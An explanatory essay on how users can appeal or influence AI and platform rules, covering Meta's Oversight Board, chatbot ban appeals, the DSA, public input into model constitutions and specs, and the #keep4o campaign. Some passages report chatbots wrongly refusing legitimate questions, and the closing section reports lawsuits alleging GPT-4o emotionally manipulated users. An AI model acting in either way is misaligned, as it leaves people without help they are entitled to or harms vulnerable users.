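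The Board ruled for Meta in February 2024 because Meta's policy on manipulated media banned only videos altered with AI to make people appear to say things they had not said. This video appeared to show Biden doing something he had not done, and its maker had not used AI. The Board called the policy incoherent. It recommended that Meta extend the policy to audio and to invented actions, regardless of the tool used, and label misleading material instead of removing it when it broke no other rule. Meta announced wider labelling that April. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the labelling of AI-made or altered content among the key recommendations Meta adopted.

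The person who appealed lost and the video stayed up, but the policy changed for everybody. An ordinary appeals desk would have closed the case after finding that Meta had followed its rule. The Board published its reasons, so people outside the case could see what was wrong with the policy. The Board could also recommend a new policy, and Meta had to respond publicly within 60 days. Meta could have refused, but it would have had to explain why, and journalists and regulators could have examined the explanation.

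Precedent also links individual cases to rules. The Board's earlier decisions guide its later ones, and Meta has committed to consider applying a ruling to identical posts in a similar context. This can help people who never appealed, although Meta decides whether applying the ruling more widely is feasible.

### How often recommendations change rules

Social Media Today reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations, but that figure is probably too high. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a nearly identical 74%, which includes recommendations that were still in progress and those that Meta described as work it already did.

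The record looks less impressive when only recommendations about policy are counted. The appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 lists 43 of these, of which 6 are complete, 34 are in progress and 3 are for the long term. It covers only 89 of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by then, apparently because it omits those closed earlier, so 6 out of 43 isn't the overall success rate either.

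Some changes had measurable effects. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes how Meta, following the Board's guidance, made its notices more specific when it removed posts after government reports. Over a year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) reports that Instagram posts containing an Iranian protest slogan increased by 29% after the Board ruled on the slogan. The ruling may have allowed more of these posts to stay up, but events in Iran could also have led people to write more of them.

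Even a better rule may not help if the company enforces it badly. In November 2025 someone posted a video on Facebook that appeared to show a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review (Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026)). Both appealed. Ten months after the video went up, the Board ordered its removal because it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026)). More than two years after the Biden case, the Board also called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

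### Filing appeals as a group

A group can use many appeals to show that a rule or its enforcement is failing. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about posts attacking Roma, migrants, LGBTQI+ people and religious minorities. The Centre found against the platform in 84% of the cases where it reviewed the content. Nearly all the posts were in Slovak, and automated filters had either missed them or never assessed them. A large batch of such posts is stronger evidence than a single one that the platforms moderate Slovak badly, but it can't show how badly because digiQ chose which posts to dispute.

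The Centre rules on each dispute separately and makes no general observations about policy, so digiQ could not get a ruling on the filters. But the Centre passed the group's cases to the European Commission and the EU's board of national regulators for a report on systemic risks. Article 35 of the DSA lists compliance with out-of-court decisions as one way for the largest platforms to reduce those risks. These cases may therefore lead regulators to put pressure on platforms, even if the platforms ignore every decision.

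*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a more direct route for AI systems. People could petition to amend a rule, and whoever made the rule would have to respond. Institutions would also review recurring complaints together. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that reviewers need a guaranteed right to see the evidence, and the Centre's thousands of default decisions support this.

### What users of ChatGPT and Claude can appeal

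Account bans have the clearest procedure. Anthropic asks banned users to log in and complete a form, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. OpenAI sends many users an appeal link by email and has a web form for those who cannot find it. Both companies decide these appeals themselves. OpenAI also mentions another route for people in the UK, Australia and Brazil, for actions covered by regulation there.

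Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and 11% of appeals succeeded. No AI Lockout, a campaign site that collects such figures, reports in *Public Data* that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The appeal rate was almost the same, but only 3% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, reviewed appeals more generously or banned different kinds of accounts, but we can't tell which from the totals. We also can't assume that the bans nobody appealed were correct. Some of those account owners were probably spammers who opened another account, while others may have given up.

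Individual appeals can also be a clumsy way to fix a fault that affects many users. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, rvarella asked why the company was rejecting appeals after a bug had reportedly closed accounts. Someone confirmed in a reply that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. So people with the same problem each had to notice and pursue it separately.

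OpenAI also accepts appeals when it acts against something a user has published, such as a custom version of ChatGPT in its GPT Store. The appeal pages at both companies cover enforcement against accounts or content, not ordinary refusals in private chats. Users can rate the answer or write to support, but neither company promises a second decision with reasons. Users also have nothing to appeal when a company changes a model's behaviour for everyone. The Claude Code users who objected to the lower reasoning setting had to persuade Anthropic through public complaints and feedback.

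### How far the Digital Services Act reaches

The DSA does little to fill these gaps, even though it now applies more strictly to ChatGPT. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks.

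Those duties do not give a user the right to appeal a refusal. The appeal rights in Articles 20 and 21 of the *Digital Services Act* are in a section on online platforms, which store users' content and distribute it to the public. A search engine is a different category, and a private chat is not distributed to anyone. The GPT Store is closer to a platform because users publish custom GPTs there, so a user has a stronger claim to these rights if OpenAI removes their GPT.

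The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is still unclear whether the chat function will get its own designation. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks because it is a system related to search. Vetted researchers will also be able to request data, which could help a group of users document a pattern of refusals.

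According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some of Claude's features fall within the DSA, and Anthropic's EU audience was well below 45 million in the six months to October 2025. Services that reach 45 million users can face extra duties, but Articles 20 and 21 also apply to smaller platforms, except micro and small enterprises. Appeals Centre Europe covers six social media services and no AI assistants.

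### Why a refusal is harder to appeal than a removed post

When a social network removes a post, it has a copy of the post, a date and usually a rule that the post allegedly broke. A reviewer can check the post against the rule and restore the post. When a chatbot refuses to answer a nurse's question about a drug dose, no moderator has made the decision, and the nurse may not know whether the refusal came from training, a prompt or a filter. Anthropic trains Claude to apply principles through its own reasoning "rather than simply memorising a list of banned topics". This may produce better answers in unusual cases, but it can leave the nurse without a specific rule to cite in an appeal.

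The remedy is also more complicated. Even if a reviewer agrees with the nurse, there is no answer to restore. A member of staff could write one, but the chatbot might still refuse the next nurse. To prevent that, the company has to change the system for everyone who asks something similar, including people who might use the answer to hurt somebody. An appeal against a refusal is therefore close to a request for a rule change from the start.

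Refusals are also easy to work around. The nurse can rephrase the question, try again or ask another chatbot, so they will rarely spend twenty minutes on an appeal. If the second attempt works, the reviewer may conclude that there was no problem. Other people cannot report the refusal because they never saw it. Each user knows only about their own case, even though the developer may know about thousands of similar ones.

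A useful appeals procedure for refusals would probably accept cases in batches. A nurses' association could submit 200 legitimate questions with the answers the chatbot gave, and the developer would have to say by a fixed date which refusals it considered mistakes, what it would change and why it stood by the rest. The association could then run the same questions again. The developer would need some protection against spam, especially now that AI can write complaints in bulk, but it could prioritise recognised professional or consumer groups without excluding others.

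### The case for contesting the rules themselves

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to challenge an AI company's decisions collectively. Companies say they want AI to serve the public interest, but people disagree about what that means. A poll can identify what most people prefer and still overlook harm to a minority. A citizens' panel can deliberate more carefully, but if the company sets its agenda, it may never discuss the most contentious questions. Outsiders therefore need a way to object to decisions, including those a company made after consulting the public. The possibility of a challenge also gives the company a reason to pay attention before anyone objects.

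Existing appeals fall short of this because most of them handle individual complaints. Letting groups file them would help, but Cohen and Suzor point out that a court or tribunal can only enforce limits that already exist. Groups also need to be able to contest the limits. They set out three conditions:

- People must be able to organise, with formal routes for groups both when a company makes rules and when it enforces them. Access should not depend on an invitation.
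- Power must be divided, so that auditors, safety staff and others who check a company's decisions have some protection from dismissal by the people they check.
- The public must have independent information, for example from outside audits, public reports of incidents and rights to request company records.

Cohen and Suzor use OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 to show why the second condition is hard to meet. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent used its formal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. But it did not explain its decision convincingly, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back. The formal separation of powers did not determine who prevailed. Google also dissolved an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed hands.

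The Australian government's "robodebt" scheme, which unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients, shows why several routes may be necessary. Complaints, a social media campaign, press reports, a class action and official inquiries together exposed it. Cohen and Suzor do not test how much each contributed, and their argument is mainly theoretical. Who should represent the public also remains a hard problem, since well-funded groups can use formal procedures more easily than people with little time or money. They suggest admitting participants by objective criteria and supporting them financially, but a developer would still have to choose between groups that want opposite rules.

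### Whether appeals only make companies look fair

Some legal scholars think appeals can strengthen a company's authority without giving anyone else power over it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites Evelyn Douek's criticism of the Oversight Board, which depends on Meta to provide data and act on its findings. A court-like procedure can improve how Meta applies its rules, but it doesn't justify Meta's power to make them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman similarly described how organisations earn deference by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice. A company could even use its appeals process to argue that it doesn't need regulation.

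The record at Appeals Centre Europe supports this criticism, since platforms didn't give it the disputed content in most cases and seldom confirmed that they had followed its decisions. But the criticism would go too far if it dismissed all appeals as ineffective, because the Czech photographer got the picture back and the Biden case contributed to a new labelling policy. The published decisions also give campaigners and regulators evidence they would otherwise have to collect themselves.

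A group deciding whether to appeal can look at how much control the company keeps over the process. If the company chooses the cases, withholds evidence and can ignore the result without explanation, appeals are unlikely to change the rule. They may still be worth filing, because some members could get their accounts or posts back and the rejections will document the pattern. But the group should continue its other efforts while it waits.

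## Taking part in writing the rules

Appeals begin after a company has made its rule, but some developers have also asked outsiders what the rules should be. This requires little of participants, and developers risk little as long as they can ignore the answers.

In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) divide Hirschman's idea of voice into two kinds. Affective voice, such as a viral complaint, tries to move or persuade people. Effective voice, such as a vote, has a binding effect under a transparent procedure. Effective voice is rare in the online communities they discuss, though affective voice is widespread. A user can reach people around the world with one post, but an administrator can often remove that user without consulting anyone.

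Groups sometimes win through affective voice alone. Reddit's moderators had no vote on who ran the company, yet Frey and Schneider credit their revolt with bringing down a chief executive. But a group that wins this way has to build the same pressure again for its next demand, which a group with a vote doesn't need to do.

Four questions help to show which kind of voice a consultation offers:

- Who sets the agenda? If a company asks people only to rank answers, they can't propose that it keep an old model running.
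- Who takes part, and whom does the selection leave out?
- What must the developer do with the result? It might have to adopt it, reply to it in public or do nothing.
- Who can check that the new text reflects what people asked for, and that the model follows the text?

### A constitution written by 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, trained a language model on principles gathered from the public. They believed they were the first to do this. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not match by race because the survey company did not track it. After a pilot produced poor data, they also screened out people who had neither read about generative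 AI nor discussed it with family or friends. This probably excluded some people who are affected by AI but don't use it.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and each participant had to vote on 30 before writing one. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. The statements they considered irrelevant included demands that this method of training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because new principles would not give a model the means to report anything.

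To choose among the statements, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and estimated how likely a random member of each group was to agree with a statement. It then multiplied the two figures:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement. If the groups are equally large, it has 67.5% support overall, but it scores only 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was already using.

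They merged similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model uses such principles to pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers like the ones the model picks.

The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

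The two models scored about the same on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with a comparatively large drop for disability. It explained why scientists think the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model declined to answer questions of political opinion more often than the other model did.

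Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness between the models. On a second scale, their ratings put the models 22 points apart, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. But Huang and colleagues label that scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

The experiment makes it hard to argue that public input must produce a worse model, but it is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so nobody asked them what the model should do when honesty and kindness conflict, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

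Anthropic had not promised to adopt the result, and it continued to write Claude's constitution itself. But when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights drawn from this research.

### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 and gave the public two weeks to comment, as The Decoder reported. That feedback form is now closed. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more elaborate OpenAI exercise involving about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

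These participants did not read the Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and gave reasons. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with its rankings most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

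The 80% measures the ranker's agreement with participants, not how many people endorse the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI also chose contentious prompts, and everyday requests might have given a higher figure.

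OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording. In one, a reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted edits, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response in a survey of a million people.

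OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, including a change to its guidance on political content. It declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and put off a decision on erotica for adults. There was a reasonable case for caution, because participants had judged one answer at a time. A participant could like a persuasive political message without approving of a system that can send a different one to every voter.

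Even so, the company made the final decision on the questions where it and the public disagreed. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore had more influence over defaults, many of which users can already override, than over the limits users cannot override.

OpenAI released the survey data, so outsiders can look for disagreements the company did not pursue, but they cannot see the arguments made in the internal review. The company also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

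Anthropic later invited Claude users to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. Nearly 81,000 took part, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, about 80 times as many as in either earlier exercise. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) adds that they came from 159 countries. Anthropic uses findings from this kind of research when it changes Claude's behaviour. But these participants had less say over the text than those in the earlier exercises, because they answered questions about their lives rather than proposing or voting on rules. People who don't use Claude were not included.

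### How the specifications change today

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises the Spec. Anyone who works there can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Public feedback is one reason for changes, along with problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says many past changes came from the public, through feedback forms, published criticism and surveys.

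Outsiders can follow the procedure fairly easily. OpenAI keeps the Spec in a public repository where people can compare versions, although it does not announce every update in a blog post. In March 2026 it released test scenarios for checking whether its models behave as the Spec describes. A group could run these before a campaign to find out whether it needs a new rule or only better compliance with an existing one.

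In the most recent revision, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, and retired most of its detailed guidance on style (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. However, the instruction to control the side effects of a model's actions moved from the top level, which users cannot override, to a level where they can. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had cut a section on loving humanity as if it were a matter of style. Critics could notice these changes because the Spec is published, but they had no way to block them.

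Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The company published the current version in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models with contributing. Anyone may copy the text and adapt it for another model without permission, but doing so has no effect on Claude.

Neither company's published account describes a user or outside body having a vote or a veto over the text. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. This gives the trustees real power, but users do not elect them, and choosing directors is much less direct than amending the rules. There are also few outside standards to hold the companies to. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery,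 Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write these documents.

### Councils, cooperatives and community-run models

Frey and Schneider list ballots, petitions and board seats among the ways to compel an organisation to act. These suggest several stronger arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | What members could control | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Elected user council | Changes to the rules, if the council has a veto; otherwise only advice | A charter that the company cannot cancel by itself |
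| Cooperative | The board, and through it the service's prompts, filters, prices and policies | Money to run the service and members who take part |
| Community-governed open-weight model | The training and settings of their own version | Computing power and people who can maintain the model |

From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on some changes to its terms, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes, and nearly nine in ten opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million voters, and the company went ahead. Voters faced Olson's collective action problem, since each had little reason to vote when a single vote was unlikely to affect the result, and the threshold let Facebook treat low turnout as consent.

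With an elected council, only a few dozen people would need to study a draft that most users would never open. They could also ask the company for evidence. But if the council depended on the company's approval, the company could dissolve it, as Twitter did with its Trust and Safety Council. The council would also represent only account holders, and a job applicant whom the model rejects may not have an account.

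In a cooperative, the members own the service, so the managers cannot abolish their votes. READ-COOP, a cooperative whose members include archives and universities, runs Transkribus, an AI tool that transcribes historical handwriting. These members share a need and can pay to meet it. A cooperative of ordinary chatbot users would find it much harder to raise the money to train a leading model. It could rent one from a developer instead. Its members would then control the system prompt and filters, but the developer would still control the training and could retire the model.

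A community that starts from an open-weight model avoids that dependence, at least for the version it has downloaded. In 2022, more than a thousand researchers in a project called BigScience released BLOOM, a language model with an ethical charter and a licence that prohibits certain uses. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, so even a project of this size needed a sponsor.

People who lose an argument in such a community can copy the model and run it under different rules. Frey and Schneider point out that copying open-source software can take a single command, although persuading others to move is harder. The ability to copy the model protects a minority from being stuck with the majority's choices, but it also means that people can avoid a safety rule by running their own copy without it.

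Groups can ask for a say in the rules of one service rather than control of a whole model. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova, Shelby and Ma propose that communities help draft a service's user agreement and that companies pay them for the work. The agreement would cover how people can refuse parts of the system, report harm and obtain redress. They explored the idea in a workshop with a South African start-up whose AI helps people report gender-based violence. The approach suits this kind of service because the company can find the people most at risk, and a standard contract may overlook their needs. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot with a billion users. Rakova and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to avoid accountability, and note that taking part can be dangerous for some groups, such as undocumented migrants.

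### The case against deciding by vote

A majority can vote for rules that harm a minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this problem with Collective Constitutional AI, which it describes as a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula was meant to prevent this harm, but it protects only minorities who vote alike across many subjects. Suppose a rule would make a chatbot useless to the 5% of people who use screen readers, who are spread evenly across both groups. If they all object and everyone else agrees, 95% of each group agrees, so the rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

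Democracies usually protect some rights from being removed by an ordinary vote. A developer could do the same by guaranteeing, for example, that no vote can remove access for disabled people. Somebody still has to decide which rights to protect, and at present the developer does.

The same formula can also give too much power to a small group that manipulates it. A statement supported by 90% of each of two groups scores 0.81. If a few dozen organised participants vote against everything and the software treats them as a third group, with 10% support among them, the score falls to about 0.08. A rule designed to protect minorities can thus let people who imitate a minority veto a statement. Companies can make this harder by inviting people at random instead of letting them volunteer, and by checking that each participant is a real person. But random selection also excludes most of the people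 who care enough to organise, including those with the best reasons to do so. A fair process could choose voters at random and give organised groups the right to present proposals and evidence to them.

The safety objection is stronger for some rules than for others. If users vote for a warmer default tone and dislike the result, they can change it back, but loosening a rule on dangerous chemistry could hurt people who have never used the system. Participants in OpenAI's survey could not see risks that arise only when millions of people use a model, and the company concluded that larger changes needed more deliberation and expert advice. That is a good argument against treating quick rankings as binding, but it is less persuasive against a citizens' panel that has heard the evidence and discussed it over several weekends.

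*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public choose the objectives and experts write the rules to achieve them. This works well when the questions left to experts are purely technical, but often they also involve value judgments. Most people would agree that a chatbot should protect a user in despair, but whether it should alert someone without that user's consent is as much a question about privacy as a clinical one. Experts can say what is likely to happen in each case, but they have no special authority to decide which outcome matters more.

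Developers' staff are not neutral judges either. A company that earns more from longer chatbot conversations has a financial interest in the rule about how readily the chatbot ends them. Users know a good deal about how that rule affects them, and a bad choice is easy to reverse, so the rule would be a sensible place to try a binding vote.

A group invited to a consultation has some bargaining power before it accepts, because the developer wants to be able to say that the group took part. The group could ask for the right to add subjects to the agenda, a deadline for the developer's reply, a reason for each proposal the developer rejects, and a chance to comment on the final wording. Meta already accepts some of these terms in its dealings with the Oversight Board. If a developer refuses even to give reasons, the group may do better to publish its own proposals and work to make them hard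 to ignore.

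## Protesting in public while staying with the service

Users can protest in public without an invitation from the developer, starting with just a hashtag, and keep using the service. The developer could lose goodwill, staff time and perhaps some subscribers, but it can also wait for people to get tired. #keep4o, the campaign to save OpenAI's GPT-4o model, won its main demand in about a day and lost it again six months later. The company and the model were the same both times, which makes the case useful for studying what made the difference.

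### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and many users liked its warm, chatty manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit, users filled the thread with complaints. By noon on 8 August Altman had agreed to bring the model back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and said OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Free users did not get it back, but on 12 August Altman announced that all paying users had it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

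Users who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that users noticed the switching late that month, and that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that it could happen in the middle of a conversation. Users started a petition against the switching, but OpenAI continued it.

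In November, according to VentureBeat, a spokesperson said OpenAI had set no date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model in 15 days. It said that newer models had the personality improvements people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Protesters revived an old petition, flooded the comments on one of Altman's livestreams and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI retired the model on 13 February as planned, though business and education customers could use it inside custom GPTs until 3 April.

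### What has happened since

The campaign to save GPT-4o is still going, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. On 28 February, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with placards and hundreds of paper cranes. In July, an Austrian digital rights group and its allies asked OpenAI to publish the weights (the trained parameters) of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. In October, a supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model as an archive, without its training data or methods. By then the main petition had 23,930 signatures. The campaigners had gone from asking for the model back to asking OpenAI not to destroy it, and OpenAI had not responded.

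Software developers are now losing GPT-4o too. On 14 October OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove the model from its API on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026). In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The company gave no reason for the shorter period.

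A similar dispute is under way over OpenAI's plan to retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December 2026, a month after announcing the decision. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* calls for the old mode to remain available alongside the new one.

### What the first week's posts show

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them into ten overlapping categories, though most posts fitted none. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

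Lai also studied when users went beyond grief and claimed a right to choose or to be consulted. Lai used software to search the posts for phrases about lost choice and for the language of rights. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. The difference between the two groups in expressions of grief and betrayal was small enough to be due to chance.

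The result about rights depends on very few posts. Lai's percentages and margins of error imply that only about 83 posts mentioned lost choice. Of these, 31 used openly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of the 31 (51.6%) also used the language of rights. The rate in the other 52 or so was about 13%, no higher than in posts that didn't mention choice, so the whole difference comes from the 31. With so few posts, the true rate for coercive wording could easily be anywhere from 35% to 68%, and Lai treats the result as suggestive only. People who feel strongly about rights may also be quicker to write "forced", so we can't tell whether feeling coerced led people to invoke rights.

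The #keep4o movement drew much stronger conclusions from these numbers. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) says that Lai's analysis proved the uprising "mathematically predictable" and that users who lose their choice are twice as likely to join it. But everyone in Lai's sample was already posting under the campaign's hashtag, so the study cannot show what makes people join.

### Eight months of posts

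Wu followed the campaign from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as the one in dispute, sorted the posts by main theme, users' reasons and users' demands. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service or using GPT-4o through the API. The largest group, at 15.3%, was about how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it.

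Lai suggests that so few people discussed moving partly because many users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that without the model "he's not Rui". A rival service could not supply Rui, so users could only press OpenAI to change its mind, as Hirschman's account of voice would predict when leaving is no use. After 13 February, however, ChatGPT no longer offered the model either, so these users' loyalty to it gave them little reason to stay with OpenAI.

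The 2.3% may also understate how many people were thinking of leaving. People who had moved to another chatbot in August had less reason to post under #keep4o in December. Wu left out replies, where people might well have exchanged practical advice. The coding is provisional. Wu compared how five AI models and one person coded the reasons in 200 posts, and they agreed fairly well. But Wu has not yet done the same for themes, which produced the 2.3%, or for demands.

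### Why OpenAI gave in once and then refused

Six explanations seem plausible. Comparing the August and February decisions provides a rough test, because a condition that was the same both times cannot by itself explain why the outcome changed.

| Explanation | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | OpenAI had not expected the protest | OpenAI knew how attached some users were |
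| Paying users | Subscribers lost the model | Subscribers lost the model |
| Cost of restoring it | Low, since OpenAI still ran it for developers | Probably still low, for the same reason |
| Usage | GPT-4o had been the default until that day | 0.1% of users chose it daily, by OpenAI's count |
| Replacements | GPT-5, which many users found colder | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with adjustable tone |
| Safety | OpenAI had admitted weaknesses in the model | Families had also sued |

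Payment explains who got the model back in August, but not why subscribers failed in February. Payment may not have decided the outcome in August either. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some users were cancelling subscriptions, but Turley said that ChatGPT's overall usage had risen since GPT-5 came out (*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

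Cost does not explain very well why OpenAI restored GPT-4o after removing it in August but retired it in February. Turley said the company had removed it in August to simplify ChatGPT, not to save money, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. Putting the option back in a menu was a small concession. In February OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers, so it could have kept the option, although every old model takes up some computing power and staff attention. OpenAI said retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

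Whether the protest surprised OpenAI better explains both outcomes. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports Altman's admission that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. OpenAI learned this from the August protest. By January it had already allowed for the anger when it set the date, so more of it gave the company no new reason to change its mind.

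The movement put ChatGPT's total at about 800 million users. If OpenAI calculated the 0.1% from a similar total, it represented about 800,000 people a day. Most users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among subscribers must have been higher. If one user in twenty paid, it would have been 2%. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o*, added that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 models and they had to switch back by hand. These are fair objections to using 0.1% as a measure of demand, because OpenAI's own design had pushed the number down. But even 2% would mean that nearly all subscribers used something else on a given day, and OpenAI had said in August that it would decide based on usage.

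Replacement models probably weakened the campaign by dividing it. In August, some people had wanted a warmer chatbot, while others would accept only GPT-4o. OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The movement replied that GPT-5.1 was colder than GPT-4o, but users satisfied with the new settings had no reason to keep protesting. If OpenAI's account is right, the campaign did change later models, although OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release.

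The safety explanation is harder to judge. Concern about GPT-4o grew between the two decisions. Seven lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that the model had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations, which gave OpenAI a legal reason to withdraw it. But the January announcement did not give safety as a reason, and the company kept the model available to developers and some business customers. OpenAI may have thought the risk was greatest among ordinary ChatGPT users, or safety may have mattered less than falling usage.

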